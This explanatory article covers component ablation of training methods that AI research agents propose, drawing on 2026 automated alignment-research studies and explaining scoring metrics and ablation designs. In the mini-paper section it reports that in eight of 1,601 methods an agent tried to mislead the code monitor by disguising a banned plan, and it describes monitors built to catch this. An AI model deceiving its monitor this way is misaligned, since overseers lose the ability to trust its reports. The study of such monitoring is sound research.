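# Component ablation of methods proposed by AI research agents

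## Research agents and the many-component methods they propose

Component ablation tests which parts of a machine-learning method produce its results. An experimenter removes one part or replaces it with something neutral, trains and tests the method again, and compares the new score with the old one. Researchers have long done this with their own methods. They now also need to do it with methods that AI systems design, because these systems choose among methods by score, and the highest-scoring method often combines many changes.

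A research agent might propose a training recipe that makes a language model far less likely to lie under pressure. The recipe has six kinds of training data, a filter on the examples and a rule about which weights may change. Its high score doesn't show which of these parts produced the improvement, or which a user could remove without lowering the score.

A research agent is an AI system that proposes a method, writes the code, runs the experiment and uses the result to choose its next proposal. A component is any part of a method that someone can remove or replace on its own while the rest still runs, such as a term in the training loss, a data filter or a set of examples. The full method is the agent's method with every component, and the baseline is the starting point with none of them, often the model before any training. An ablation removes or replaces a component and measures the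 method again.

### The search loop

The simplest form of the search is a short loop. In *autoresearch*, a 2026 project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent receives a program and a metric, proposes a change to the code, trains briefly, and keeps the change only if the metric improves. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), a paper on automated research with four-legged robots, gives this description and adds that such a loop, without outside direction, tends to settle into local refinements of the current best configuration.

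Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published two studies in 2026 that apply the same rule within more elaborate procedures. Both use automated alignment researchers (AARs), Anthropic's term for Claude-based agents that research alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend.

The April study concerns weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model is trained using only labels from a weaker one. This stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the weak teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the strong student, two open models small enough that each fine-tuning run takes under two hours. The agents had to train the student to judge which of two chat replies is better. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel in separate sandboxes. Each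 began with a different and deliberately vague direction. For example, the researchers suggested that one copy use interpretability tools and that another think about reweighting the data, according to Anthropic's plain-language account, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Beyond that, the researchers prescribed no workflow. Each agent trained a student, sent the student's predictions to a remote server and received a score. The agents also posted findings to a shared forum and code to shared storage, so that each could use the others' work.

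Wen and colleagues kept the test labels out of the sandboxes but let the agents submit as often as they liked, which they concede made the test set more like a validation set. Their headline figure is therefore a hill-climbing score, which an agent sees and tries to raise during its search, rather than a score on a held-out benchmark, which the agent neither sees nor optimizes.

For the August study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave the agents a more regular routine. They chose ten alignment failures, among them deception, jailbreaks, hallucination and sycophancy (caving to a user's stated belief), and attacked each one separately in an open model of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Four agents first surveyed the literature. Then five AARs, running on Claude Opus 4.8, searched side by side for up to 48 hours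 or until the scores stopped rising. Each repeated this cycle:

1. Read the shared survey and the leaderboard, search the web, and rank a few candidate methods.
2. Write up the favourite as a short paper that covers the loss, the data and the settings, before seeing any result.
3. Submit the code to a monitor, itself a Claude model, which rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy answers from the AAR or a larger model.
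4. Train the target model for about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU.
5. Send the trained weights to a separate evaluator and wait for the scores.
6. Post the result to the forum with a snapshot of the code. The leaderboard ranks all methods by score.

Every cycle starts as a fresh session, with only a memory file to carry over what the agent has already tried. The forum makes it easy to extend the code behind a high score, as Chen and colleagues intended. They wanted agents to build on one another's work instead of repeating it.

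The evaluator also disqualifies methods that damage general ability, which it measures with MMLU for academic knowledge, GSM8K for school mathematics and IFEval for following instructions. A method is disqualified if its 95% confidence interval on any of these tests is entirely below the untrained model's. Each failure also has a held-out benchmark, which the operating system prevents the agents from accessing.

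### How the two studies score a method

The weak-to-strong study uses performance gap recovered (PGR), which Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced. It needs three measurements: the performance of the weak teacher, the performance of the strong model after training on the teacher's labels, and the performance of the strong model after training on the true labels, which serves as a ceiling. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes the formula out:

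PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 1. For example, if the teacher had 60% accuracy, the ceiling were 80% and the student reached 75%, the student would score 15/20, or 0.75.

Two researchers from the weak-to-strong study spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000. In earlier work, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model and typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. Adding a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Because the two methods differ only in that term, comparing them is an ablation. The agents' best score has no such comparison,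 since the method that scored 0.23 may differ from theirs in any number of ways.

The August study uses headroom closed, the share of the distance from the untrained model's score to a perfect score that a method covers:

headroom closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the untrained target model's score on the benchmark, and the optimum is 1. A negative value means training made the model worse.

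PGR and headroom closed start and end at different points. The PGR scale ends at the strong model's performance with full supervision, whereas headroom closed ends at a perfect score, which a 2-billion-parameter model may be unable to reach. A PGR of 0 is the weak teacher's performance. A strong model trained on the teacher's labels, with none of an agent's components, usually scores above that, so part of an agent's PGR usually comes from plain fine-tuning.

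Each alignment failure has three to five hill-climbing benchmarks. The agents in the August study try to raise the geometric mean of the headroom closed across them, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* fractions. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. A method that leaves any benchmark at or below the baseline scores zero. Chen and colleagues chose this score so that agents would have to improve every benchmark.

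The geometric mean probably encourages bundling as well. Agents read in their briefing that the lowest benchmark limits the total, along with a hint for improving each benchmark. An obvious response is to add a component for whichever benchmark lags, and then another to protect the general abilities that the evaluator checks. In a later ablation, a component that only raises one lagging benchmark above the baseline can look responsible for the entire score, because the geometric mean falls to zero without it.

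### What the bundles contain

The agents in the August study proposed 1,601 methods across all their runs, and Chen and colleagues sorted these methods by component. Supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate example answers, is the main training method in 56% of them. Preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, is the main method in 28%. Most methods then add several of the following components.

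| Addition | What it does | Share of methods |
|---|---|---|
| Capability-retain anchor | Holds the model near its original behaviour, through a penalty for drifting away or a helping of ordinary instruction data | 63% |
| Example filtering | Keeps a generated example only if it passes a rule or agrees with other samples | 56% |
| Matched pairs | Builds near-identical examples that differ in one respect, such as whether the user applies pressure | 55% |
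| Adversarial wrappers | Decorates prompts with jailbreak text, injected instructions or false premises | 41% |
| Activation steering | Adds or removes a direction in the model's internal states that corresponds to a behaviour | 24% |
| Unlikelihood term | Lowers the probability of unwanted words during training | 19% |

These shares add up to 258%, so a method uses about 2.6 of the six on average. The data itself also has several components. Templated examples appear in 94% of methods, a public dataset in 88%, and the target model's own outputs in 74%. About half of all methods use all three.

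These percentages measure how often agents use a component, not how useful it is. Agents read the same literature survey and copy one another's code, so a component can become common because an early leader had it. The capability-retain anchor may well help most of the methods that include it, but its 63% share doesn't show that it does.

The best method against deception for the model Gemma-2-2B, which its agent called Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing, combines several components and closed 82% of the headroom. Its core is consistency training, which asks the model a question neutrally, records its answer, and then trains it to give the same answer when the prompt applies pressure. Some of the pressured prompts ask a question, and others start a text for the model to complete. One group of examples presents a false fact and trains the model to correct it. A matching group presents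 the true fact in the same wording and trains the model to go along with it, so that the model learns to respond to the truth of a statement rather than contradict whatever it reads. Other examples teach the model to keep obeying harmless formatting requests or preserve its ordinary behaviour. The method trains on the correction examples twice. It changes only the attention layers and freezes the rest of the network, on the theory that the frozen part stores factual knowledge.

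The agent's write-up gives a reason for each of these choices. The study's rules required the agent to write these reasons before training, so it could not invent them to fit the result. The reasons are therefore predictions, and the 82% result is a single test of all of them together.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from experienced human researchers, and the best human idea for deception had the same core as Claude's, consistency training on the model's own honest answers. Unlike Claude's method, the human proposal concentrates on prompts where the model actually gives in to pressure, and it has no twin groups of true and false statements. Anthropic says Claude's best method performed 20% better on deception than the best human one. The shared core might account for most of that performance and the agent's refinements for the rest, but it is equally possible that the human refinements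 did some harm, and the two scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Bundles in the weak-to-strong study raise the same difficulty with different ingredients. One method, with a PGR of 0.93, proceeds as follows:

- It trains a small probe on the strong model's internal states to find a direction that tracks truth without any labels.
- It resamples the training data to favour examples on which the probe and the weak teacher agree, and makes an ordinary training pass.
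- It then tries random nudges to the weights and moves towards those that make the model's answers confident and also stable when the two replies swap places.
- It repeats all of this with 16 seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run, and averages the 16 models after trimming the outliers.

A much simpler method scored 0.68. It trains first on the half of the examples about which the teacher is most confident, then on all of them at half the learning rate. The 0.93 method averages many separately trained models, which tends to help classifiers of all sorts. That alone could explain some of the gap between the two scores, so the truth-seeking probe, the method's most striking idea, may not account for all of it.

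### Complexity and score

Wen and colleagues worried that agents would keep adding tricks, perhaps twenty of them, until the method fitted only the dataset at hand and nobody could reproduce it elsewhere. They tracked three measures of complexity over the search: a grade that Claude gave the code, lines of code, and lines of pseudocode. All three rose with PGR early on, but later PGR kept rising while complexity barely changed, so the late gains must have come largely from exchanging or adjusting parts. Wen and colleagues note that such measures can overstate complexity because some components contribute nothing, though they believe the agents' own ablations had already removed most of those.

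Chen and colleagues measured complexity from the write-ups. Claude Sonnet 5 graded each one from 1 to 100 on a rubric that comes close to counting components:

| Grade | What the method contains |
|---|---|
| 1–15 | One standard training step with default settings |
| 16–35 | The basic recipe plus one extra piece |
| 36–60 | Two or three pieces stacked together |
| 61–80 | Four or five pieces, or a real multi-step pipeline |
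| 81–100 | Six or more pieces that interact across several stages |

On all ten alignment failures, the complexity grades rose as the run went on. They also correlated with the score, but scores rise over time too. A method from hour 40 draws on everything the agents have posted since the start, so it tends to be both better and more elaborate than a method from hour 2, whether or not the elaboration helps. When Chen and colleagues compared methods from the same stage of a run, the correlation shrank towards zero and in some cases reversed.

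This is decent evidence against the idea that agents win by adding more components, but it doesn't show that the components are useless. If nearly every method at a given stage already contains the component that matters, that component cannot explain why some methods score higher than others. The agents do converge in this way. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% used preference optimization. Comparing scores across the leaderboard reveals almost nothing about components that common, so measuring what one contributes requires building the method without it.

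It is unclear why complexity levelled off in the weak-to-strong study but kept rising in the August study. One study measured complexity by lines of code and the other by a grade for a written summary, and the two measures may not rise together. The agents in the weak-to-strong study could also run any experiment at any time, while those in the August study had to submit a complete method to the leaderboard at the end of each cycle. The simplest explanation may be time. The nine weak-to-strong agents ran for 800 hours in total, or close to 90 hours each, while the August study had a limit of 48 hours, so its runs may have stopped before complexity levelled off.

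### Why useless components stay in

A loop that keeps whatever scores higher lets useless components in fairly easily and has no particular reason to take them out again.

An addition with no effect leaves the true score unchanged, but measured scores are noisy, so the new version scores higher about half the time and the loop keeps it. Further useless additions are less likely to be kept, because each must beat the highest score so far. If all the scores come from the same distribution and nobody measures the current best method again, the first such addition has a 1/2 chance of setting a new record, the second 1/3, and the tenth 1/11. After ten attempts, the expected number of useless components in the method is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/11, or about two. Its recorded score has also risen through selection bias, because the loop keeps the highest of several noisy scores.

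Removing a useless component also leaves the true score unchanged, so the simpler version can replace the leader only by beating its score, not by tying it. After those ten attempts, the chance of that is 1 in 12. Testing the removal also takes a full training run, about 30 minutes of GPU time in the August study, and an agent seeking a higher score has more reason to use that time on an idea that might raise it.

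Methods accumulate unnecessary components for reasons other than luck. An agent often changes several things in one proposal, and if one of them helps, it keeps the rest too. An agent that starts from a leader's code inherits everything in it, including parts whose purpose nobody has tested. A component that helped at first can also become redundant once a later one does the same job better.

One remedy is to subtract a fixed penalty from the score for every component. Removing a useless component then raises the score, which gives an agent a reason to try it. The size of the penalty is hard to choose. If it is small relative to the noise, the loop will often miss the improvement, and if it is large, the loop will discard components with modest but real benefits. Neither PGR nor the geometric mean of headroom closed includes such a penalty. The 30-minute training limit in the August study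 partly serves the same purpose because it discourages components that take up training time, but an extra loss term or another family of templates adds almost no training time. Such components stay in the method until a person or an agent removes them and measures again.

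## What counts as a component and what replaces it

An ablation starts with a list of the method's components. Comparing the agent's code with the baseline's code is a safer way to make this list than relying on the agent's description of its method. The code produced the score, and the description may omit or misstate some of what the code does.

### Listing components from the code

The experimenter compares the exact version of the code that earned the score with the baseline's code, file by file. The comparison should cover everything that can affect a prediction: data preparation, the training loop, the configuration, and the code that turns the model's outputs into answers. The experimenter then sorts the differences into components. Each component is the smallest set of changes that someone can undo and still have a program that runs. It can be forty lines that train a probe or a single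 changed number.

Listing a method's components from its description is risky because the code may differ. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents XCIENTIST, a research-agent system that keeps records linking each idea to its code and results. In one task, the agents had to improve an existing traffic forecasting model, Graph WaveNet, by adding corrections to its predictions. Their first candidate replaced Graph WaveNet altogether and performed worse. An experimenter who trusted the proposal would have listed the correction as the only component, although the whole model had changed.

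Wang and colleagues also audited three other research-agent systems, checking 114 claims that the method described was the method run. They confirmed a mismatch in only two, but for 86 the records were not enough to decide. They later searched more widely for evidence on all the unresolved claims, including claims of other kinds, and found that about a fifth were mismatches.

XCIENTIST takes its list of components from the proposal. The code must include a way to disable or replace each listed component, and the ablation plan must have exactly one step for each. These requirements reveal any listed component left untested, but they miss components that exist only in the code.

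Small settings also count as components. Gemma-2-2B, the target model for deception, caps some of its internal scores, but faster implementations of attention skip the cap. This corrupts the training loss, according to the human-written deception proposal that Chen and colleagues reprint. Both that proposal and the winning agent's method avoid the problem by using a slower implementation. A summary of the training method could easily omit this setting, yet changing it might do more damage than removing a whole family of training examples.

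The list of components also depends on the baseline. Wen and colleagues gave their agents working code for several baselines, including plain training on the teacher's labels and training only on the labels about which the teacher is confident. Weighting examples by confidence is a new component relative to plain training, but a change to an existing component relative to confident-label training. In the August study, the baseline is an untrained model with no training code, so the agent's entire program counts as an addition. A more useful baseline would be a plain recipe written for the purpose, such as ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own neutral answers with default settings.

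### The mini-paper and the code monitor

Safeguards in the August study make an agent's description more reliable than usual. Before training, each agent writes a short paper, which Chen and colleagues call a mini-paper. It must give the loss as an equation and explain how the agent builds each part of the data. The system stores this paper under a permanent identifier before anyone sees a score and publishes it unchanged with the result.

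One monitor looks for forbidden data, and another compares the mini-paper with the code. The second monitor rejects the method if the code differs materially from what the mini-paper describes, or if the mini-paper omits a detail needed to reproduce the run. Any edit to the code requires a new approval, and the evaluator does not score a method without one.

These checks should catch a mix-up like the one with Graph WaveNet, but they don't produce a complete inventory of components. The mini-paper for the winning deception method, for instance, omits the number of examples in each family, which is set by constants in the code. Chen and colleagues also warn that the training-set sizes they collected from mini-papers may differ from what the code loaded. The monitors are language models and can make mistakes, and in eight of the 1,601 methods the agent tried to mislead the reviewer by disguising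 a banned plan. The mini-paper is most useful for naming the components and explaining their purpose, but the code is needed to determine exactly what they are.

### A worked inventory

CCS + Evolution Strategy Refinement, the weak-to-strong method with a PGR of 0.93, is a good candidate for ablation because Wen and colleagues published pseudocode for it. They reported no scores for its individual components, so an experimenter would have to measure them.

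In detail, with *p* for the model's probability that reply A is better than reply B, the method works as follows:

1. For each layer of the strong model, train a small probe on the hidden states for every pair of replies, shown in both orders. Keep the layer with the lowest loss. The probe finds a direction but not which end of it means "A is better", so choose the end that agrees with the teacher on most examples.
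2. Give each example a weight. If the probe and teacher agree, the weight is the larger of their two confidences. If they disagree, it is the smaller confidence multiplied by a small constant.
3. Draw a training set according to these weights, include both orders of each pair, and make one training pass on the teacher's probabilities.
4. Nudge the trained weights in a random direction and in the opposite direction. Compare the two versions on 200 unlabelled training examples, move towards the better one, and repeat.
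5. At test time, average the model's answer for the original order with its converted answer for the swapped order.
6. Do all of this with 16 seeds. Convert the 16 probabilities for each test example to log-odds, discard the highest and lowest 15%, and average the rest.

The comparison in step 4 uses a fitness score with no labels in it:

fitness = average of (1 − |p_original − (1 − p_swapped)|) × |2p − 1|

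The first factor is high when the model prefers the same reply in both orders, and the second is high when it is confident.

| Component | What removing it means | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Truth probe | Weight examples by the teacher's confidence alone | The agreement rule in the weights |
| Confidence-weighted resampling | Train on every example equally | The probe, which has no other use |
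| Order-swap augmentation | Train on each pair in its original order only | Nothing needs it to run |
| Warm-up pass | Use the baseline's training schedule instead | The probe, resampling and augmentation act only through it, and refinement starts from its result |
| Gradient-free refinement | Stop after the warm-up pass | The fitness score |
| Swap-consistent inference | Ask once, in the original order | Nothing needs it to run |
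| Trimmed 16-seed ensemble | Score the 16 models separately and average their PGRs | The trimming and the log-odds average |

Some of these components are nested. Removing only the probe leaves a simpler weighting in place, but removing the resampling also makes the probe useless, because the probe affects which examples the model trains on and never changes their labels. The effect of removing the resampling therefore includes any contribution from the probe, so adding the two effects counts the probe twice.

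The warm-up pass is the hardest component to remove. It is the only step that trains the model on the teacher's labels, and the weights and the probe have no effect without it. Refinement would start from an untrained model, with no information about which answers are right. The fitness score can't provide that information, because both of its factors stay the same when a model reverses all its answers, so a judge that is always right and one that is always wrong get the same score. Deleting the warm-up pass would therefore test a fully unsupervised method, which is a much bigger change than removing one component. The baseline also fine-tunes on the teacher's labels, so most of the "warm-up" isn't new. The code comparison would probably show that only the number of passes differs, which makes the baseline's schedule the natural replacement.

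The fitness score is best treated as a single component, although it has two factors. Without the confidence factor, a model that always answers 50% would get a perfect score because it never contradicts itself. Without the consistency factor, so would a model that always chooses the first reply with complete certainty. Removing either factor would therefore mostly show that the other is a bad objective on its own.

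The method swaps the order of the two replies in the probe, the augmentation, the fitness score and the final inference. Averaging over both orders at test time makes the answers symmetric no matter how the model was trained. Removing only the augmentation may therefore appear harmless, even if it would matter in a method that queries the model only once. Removing components one at a time cannot reveal this interaction.

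Three of the ablations need no new training. The experimenter can test refinement by scoring weights saved before that step, and can test the ensemble and the inference step with the same 16 trained models. The other four ablations require retraining the models. The single-model score should be the average over all 16 seeds, since choosing the best one would make the ensemble look less useful than it is.

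An experimenter can also check that the list is complete by removing all seven components at once. The resulting program should be equivalent to plain training on the teacher's labels, so its score should match the baseline's to within the usual variation between seeds. If it doesn't, the list is missing a component.

### Deletion, the baseline's default, or an inert stand-in

Of the 230 ablations that Abramovich and Chechik (2025) collected from 83 published machine-learning papers for *AblationBench*, 59% modified a component and 41% removed one. They also asked language models to propose ablations from the description of each method. The models identified removals better than modifications. For modifications, they often suggested changing a hyperparameter instead of replacing the component with a meaningful substitute.

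Deleting a component is simplest when it only adds something to the baseline, such as an extra loss term. Many components instead replace something the baseline already does, such as its learning rate or its rule for averaging predictions. The method still needs some version of these, so the ablation restores the baseline's. This measures how much the agent's choice improves on ordinary practice.

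Both approaches can change more than the experimenter intended. In the weak-to-strong method, confidence weighting affects both which examples the model sees and how many distinct ones it sees. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, half with a weight of 1 and half with a weight of 0.1, and the code draws 1,000 times with replacement. The training set will contain about 500 distinct examples on average. With equal weights it would contain about 630, and without resampling it would contain all 1,000. If the score changes after deletion, either the choice of examples or the number of distinct examples could be responsible.

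An inert stand-in avoids this problem by keeping a component's compute use and side effects while removing the information that is supposed to make it work. Here the experimenter can calculate the weights as usual and then shuffle them among the examples. The training set still has about 500 distinct examples and takes just as long to process, but a high weight no longer indicates a trustworthy label.

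| Replacement for the weights | What it would show if the score fell |
|---|---|
| Every example once | The weighting as a whole helps |
| The teacher's confidence alone | The probe adds something to the teacher's own confidence |
| The same weights, shuffled among all examples | It matters which examples get the high weights |
| The same weights, shuffled separately where the probe and teacher agree and where they disagree | The confidence values add something beyond agreement |

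A component's replacement has to be harmless as well as uninformative. If an experimenter replaced the truth probe with a random direction in the model's hidden states, that direction would probably agree with the teacher on little more than half the examples, and the weighting rule would nearly discard the rest. A drop in the score would show that the real probe is better than noise, but the method might do just as well with no probe at all. Weighting examples by the teacher's confidence is a fairer test of whether the method needs a probe.

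Wang and colleagues point out that a switch for disabling a component only makes a test possible. The experimenter still has to run the comparison, whichever replacement they choose. XCIENTIST's agents designed a memory system for language models that raised F1, a measure of answer quality, from 0.306 to 0.391. Some of its components were never tested by removal, so the improvement can be credited only to the system as a whole.

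For the traffic forecaster, the agents did run such tests. One filter was meant to exclude information that Graph WaveNet had already captured, and removing it changed the mean absolute error by only 0.0019. The agents replaced the filter with a rule that favours corrections containing new information, and removing that rule raised the error by 0.0042. The finished model's average error was 0.032 lower than Graph WaveNet's, so neither the filter nor the rule seems to account for much of the improvement, at least when removed on its own.

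### Keeping the settings fixed or retuning them

An ablation can test whether this exact recipe needs a component, or whether a recipe without the component could do as well after retuning. People often test the first and then draw a conclusion about the second.

Let S(M, h) be the true score of method M with settings h, such as the learning rate and the number of training passes. For a full method F with settings h, and the same method without component c, the two effects are:

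fixed effect = S(F, h) − S(F without c, h)

retuned effect = S(F, h) − the highest S(F without c, h′) over all settings h′ tried

If the original settings are among those tried, the retuned effect cannot be larger than the fixed effect. The difference between them is the part of the loss caused by running the reduced method with settings chosen for the full one. When scores are noisy, picking the best retuned run overstates the reduced method's performance, so the winning settings need to be rerun before the comparison. The full method should also get the same amount of tuning.

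The agent chose one warm-up pass for a method that included gradient-free refinement afterward. If refinement is removed and everything else stays fixed, the model may be undertrained, and two more ordinary passes might recover most of the drop in score. The drop is still a reason for users of the published code to keep the refinement step, but it doesn't show that weak-to-strong training needs gradient-free search.

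Not every setting needs retuning after a component is removed. If refinement is removed, the number of passes and the learning rate are worth tuning again, but the size of the random nudges no longer applies. It helps to write down the settings and the tuning budget beforehand, because an open-ended search for a replacement can turn into inventing another method.

When Wen and colleagues moved two of the agents' methods to mathematics and coding, they allowed new hyperparameters but no added or removed components. This tests whether each complete method can work there with different settings, but not whether it needs all its components.

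### Testing the matched premises

The agent that produced the winning deception method described the pairing of true and false premises as its central mechanism. The agent used 50 simple facts: 16 capitals, 10 chemical symbols, and eight each of currencies, official languages and continents. It made false versions by shifting the answers along each list, so that, for example, one country was paired with another's capital.

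Each false-premise example asks the model to continue a text that contains one of these errors. The target answer opens with a correction of three to five words, then gives the model's own belief. The matching true-premise examples have no correction, and the agent expected this contrast to keep the model from contradicting everything.

The direct test is to remove the true-premise examples and keep the false-premise ones. Replacing the removed examples with an equal number of neutral questions about the same facts keeps the amount of training the same. If the agent is right, the new model should start "correcting" statements that are already true.

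The headroom score might not reveal this, because the deception benchmarks measure whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, and a model that objects to every premise could do well when the pressure favours a falsehood. The experimenter should also count how often the model wrongly corrects true statements, using facts outside the original 50 so that the model can't rely on memorized examples. The human researcher's deception proposal includes a similar check for choosing when to stop training.

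Another replacement would test whether the true premises need to match the false ones in wording. The experimenter could keep the true premises but word them differently, so that the wording alone shows when a correction is due. If this version handles new facts just as well, the true premises may be useful but don't need to match the false ones so closely. The result would matter beyond deception, since more than half of all the agents' methods use matched pairs.

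The agent chose to train on the false-premise examples twice when the mixture also contained true premises. Without the true premises, the second pass could push the model towards contradicting everything, so an experimenter should try the reduced method with one pass before concluding that it cannot work.

The full method also needs a fresh run for comparison. Chen and colleagues report that it closed 82% of the headroom, while Anthropic gives 85% for the automated researchers on deception. Removing a component might lower the result by no more than that three-point difference.

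Chen and colleagues don't report this test, or any other experiment that removes a single component from a winning method. Their ablations change the search by reducing the number of benchmarks that agents could optimize, taking away resources such as the shared forum, or restricting the kinds of training that agents could propose. On sycophancy, agents limited to supervised fine-tuning closed at most 4.5% of the headroom, compared with 26.4% without restrictions. That is good evidence that the forbidden kinds of training were useful to the search. But each search produced its own winner, and the two winners may differ in many ways, so the gap doesn't measure what any one component contributed to the better method.

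## Removing one component, adding one, and how components interact

A component's effect depends on which other components are present when an experimenter adds or removes it. A data filter may add five points to a plain recipe but almost nothing to a method that already handles bad examples another way. Ablation designs differ in which other components are present during the test, so two designs can find very different effects for the same component and both be correct.

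### Five designs

Let v(S) be the score of the method when it contains only the components in the set S. Then v(none) is the baseline's score and v(all) is the full method's score. The definitions below use true scores and ignore noise.

Leave-one-out starts from the full method and removes one component:

leave-one-out effect of A = v(all) − v(all except A)

Add-one-in starts from the baseline and adds one component:

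add-one-in effect of A = v(A) − v(none)

Leave-one-out is useful to someone who already uses the agent's method and wants to simplify it, while add-one-in is useful to someone who wants to add a single idea from the method to an ordinary recipe.

A cumulative table adds the components one after another and lists the scores of the baseline, A, A+B, A+B+C and so on. Each component's effect is the rise from the row above:

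cumulative effect of the *k*th component = v(first *k*) − v(first *k* − 1)

A full factorial design measures all 2ⁿ combinations of *n* components. The weak-to-strong method with a PGR of 0.93 has seven components, so it has 128 combinations. Its truth probe has no effect without the confidence-weighted resampling, so 32 of these combinations duplicate others, leaving 96 distinct programs. A full factorial includes every score that the other designs use.

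The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. For an ablation, the experimenter considers every order in which the components could enter the method, takes the rise in score when A enters, and averages:

Shapley value of A = average over all orders of [v(components before A, plus A) − v(components before A)]

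The Shapley values of all the components add up to the method's total gain. Two components can be added in only two orders, so A's Shapley value is the average of its add-one-in effect and its leave-one-out effect.

### Two pairs of components with the same total gain

The interaction between two components is the amount by which their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects:

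interaction of A and B = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

In a method with only these two components, v(AB) − v(B) is the leave-one-out effect of A, and v(A) − v(neither) is its add-one-in effect. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, so an experimenter who has run both designs has also measured it.

Two invented cases show how much this matters. In both, the baseline scores 50 and the full method scores 61.

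| | Redundant pair | Interdependent pair |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 60 | 50 |
| B alone | 60 | 50 |
| A and B together | 61 | 61 |
| Add-one-in effect of each | 10 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out effect of each | 1 | 11 |
| Interaction | −9 | +11 |
| Shapley value of each | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The redundant pair might be two filters that catch mostly the same wrong labels. The interdependent pair might be a new kind of training data and a loss term that makes the model learn from it.

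Leave-one-out alone would mislead a user in either case. With the redundant pair, the user sees two components that each look worth one point, deletes both, and loses 11 points. With the interdependent pair, the two effects add up to 22 points, twice the actual gain. Add-one-in has the opposite problem, making the redundant pair look worth 20 points and the interdependent pair look worthless.

For two components, the leave-one-out effects add up to the total gain plus the interaction, and the add-one-in effects add up to the total gain minus the interaction. In either design, comparing the sum of the effects with the total gain is a simple check for interaction. The check is less reliable with more components, because a positive interaction in one pair can cancel a negative one in another.

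The Shapley value is 5.5 in both cases, and it would also be 5.5 if each component added 5.5 points regardless of the other. It divides the credit fairly in one sense, but a user deciding what to delete needs to know which of these three cases applies. Reports of Shapley values should therefore include the underlying scores.

Nested components cause a further problem. Suppose the resampling in the weak-to-strong method added 4 points without the truth probe and 6 points with it (these numbers are invented). The probe then adds 2 points when resampling is already in use. But its Shapley value is only 1, because half of the orders being averaged add the probe first, when it contributes nothing, even though nobody would choose that order.

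### Pruning and removing pairs

A user can avoid deleting both components of a redundant pair by removing one component at a time and remeasuring the rest after each removal. After deleting A, they measure B's leave-one-out effect again in the smaller method, find that it is now 10 points, and keep B. A user can save time by removing all the components that looked harmless individually in a single step. If the score doesn't fall, they can stop there. If it does, at least one of those components looked harmless only because another made up for its removal.

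Agents can do this pruning themselves. Prime Intellect, a company that builds infrastructure for training AI models, ran leave-one-out on the training recipes that agents had assembled in its autonomous speedruns, where a better record means fewer training steps. In one especially thorough round, it also let the model retune some hyperparameters, and the record improved by about 20 steps. The company attributes this to removing harmful components, though the retuning may also have contributed. All the pruning rounds together took only about 5% of the runs.

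In a larger method, an experimenter can measure the interaction of two suspects without running the full factorial:

interaction of A and B within the full method = v(all) − v(all except A) − v(all except B) + v(all except A and B)

The measured interaction between A and B may differ from the one they would have in the baseline. A third component can make A and B redundant, for example by doing part of what each does. The amount by which the third component changes their interaction is a three-way interaction, and measuring it requires four more scores.

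An interaction is worth suspecting between components that act on the same thing, such as the order-swapped training examples and the order-averaged answers in the weak-to-strong method. To test whether the averaging masks the harm from removing the swapped examples, the experimenter needs to train only two sets of models, one with those examples and one without. Scoring each set with and without averaging over both orders gives the four scores needed for the comparison.

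### Why the order of a cumulative table matters

Consider a cumulative table with four rows:

| Method | Score | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 61.2 | |
| + A | 66.2 | 5.0 |
| + A + B | 67.2 | 1.0 |
| + A + B + C | 67.7 | 0.5 |

The table gives A's effect in the baseline (5.0), B's effect in a method that already has A (1.0), and C's effect in a method that already has both (0.5). A's is an add-one-in effect, C's is a leave-one-out effect, and B's is neither, so the natural conclusion that A matters five times as much as B doesn't follow from the table.

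Suppose that B alone would score 65.9. If the experimenter had added B first, B's effect would have been 4.7 and A's 1.3, with the same final score. The published table doesn't rule this out. The rises add up to 6.5 in any order, because each row starts where the previous one ended. This would be true however strongly the components interacted, so the total is not evidence that they contribute independently.

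Published results for complete agents show the same effect with real scores. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Act As a Real Researcher*, tested AI agents on 82 tasks that resemble the work of a research intern. They combined several language models with several harnesses, the software through which a model uses files and tools. Two of the models and two of the harnesses form a complete factorial:

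| Harness | MiniMax-M2.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 56.1% | 62.2% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 56.8% | 68.3% |

Changing both the model and the harness, starting from MiniMax in Claude Code, adds 12.2 points. If the harness changes first, it adds 0.7 points and the model adds 11.5. If the model changes first, each adds 6.1. The new harness therefore accounts for either very little of the gain or half of it, depending on the order. It adds 5.4 points more with the new model than with the old one, but this interaction amounts to only four or five of the 82 tasks and could be partly chance.

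Chris Fawcett and Holger Hoos developed an older method that doesn't let the author choose the order in which components are changed. They designed it for solvers with many settings, where an automatic tuner has found a configuration that beats the default and someone wants to know which changes account for the improvement. The method starts from the default. At each step, it tries every remaining change and keeps the one that improves performance most, until it reaches the tuned configuration.

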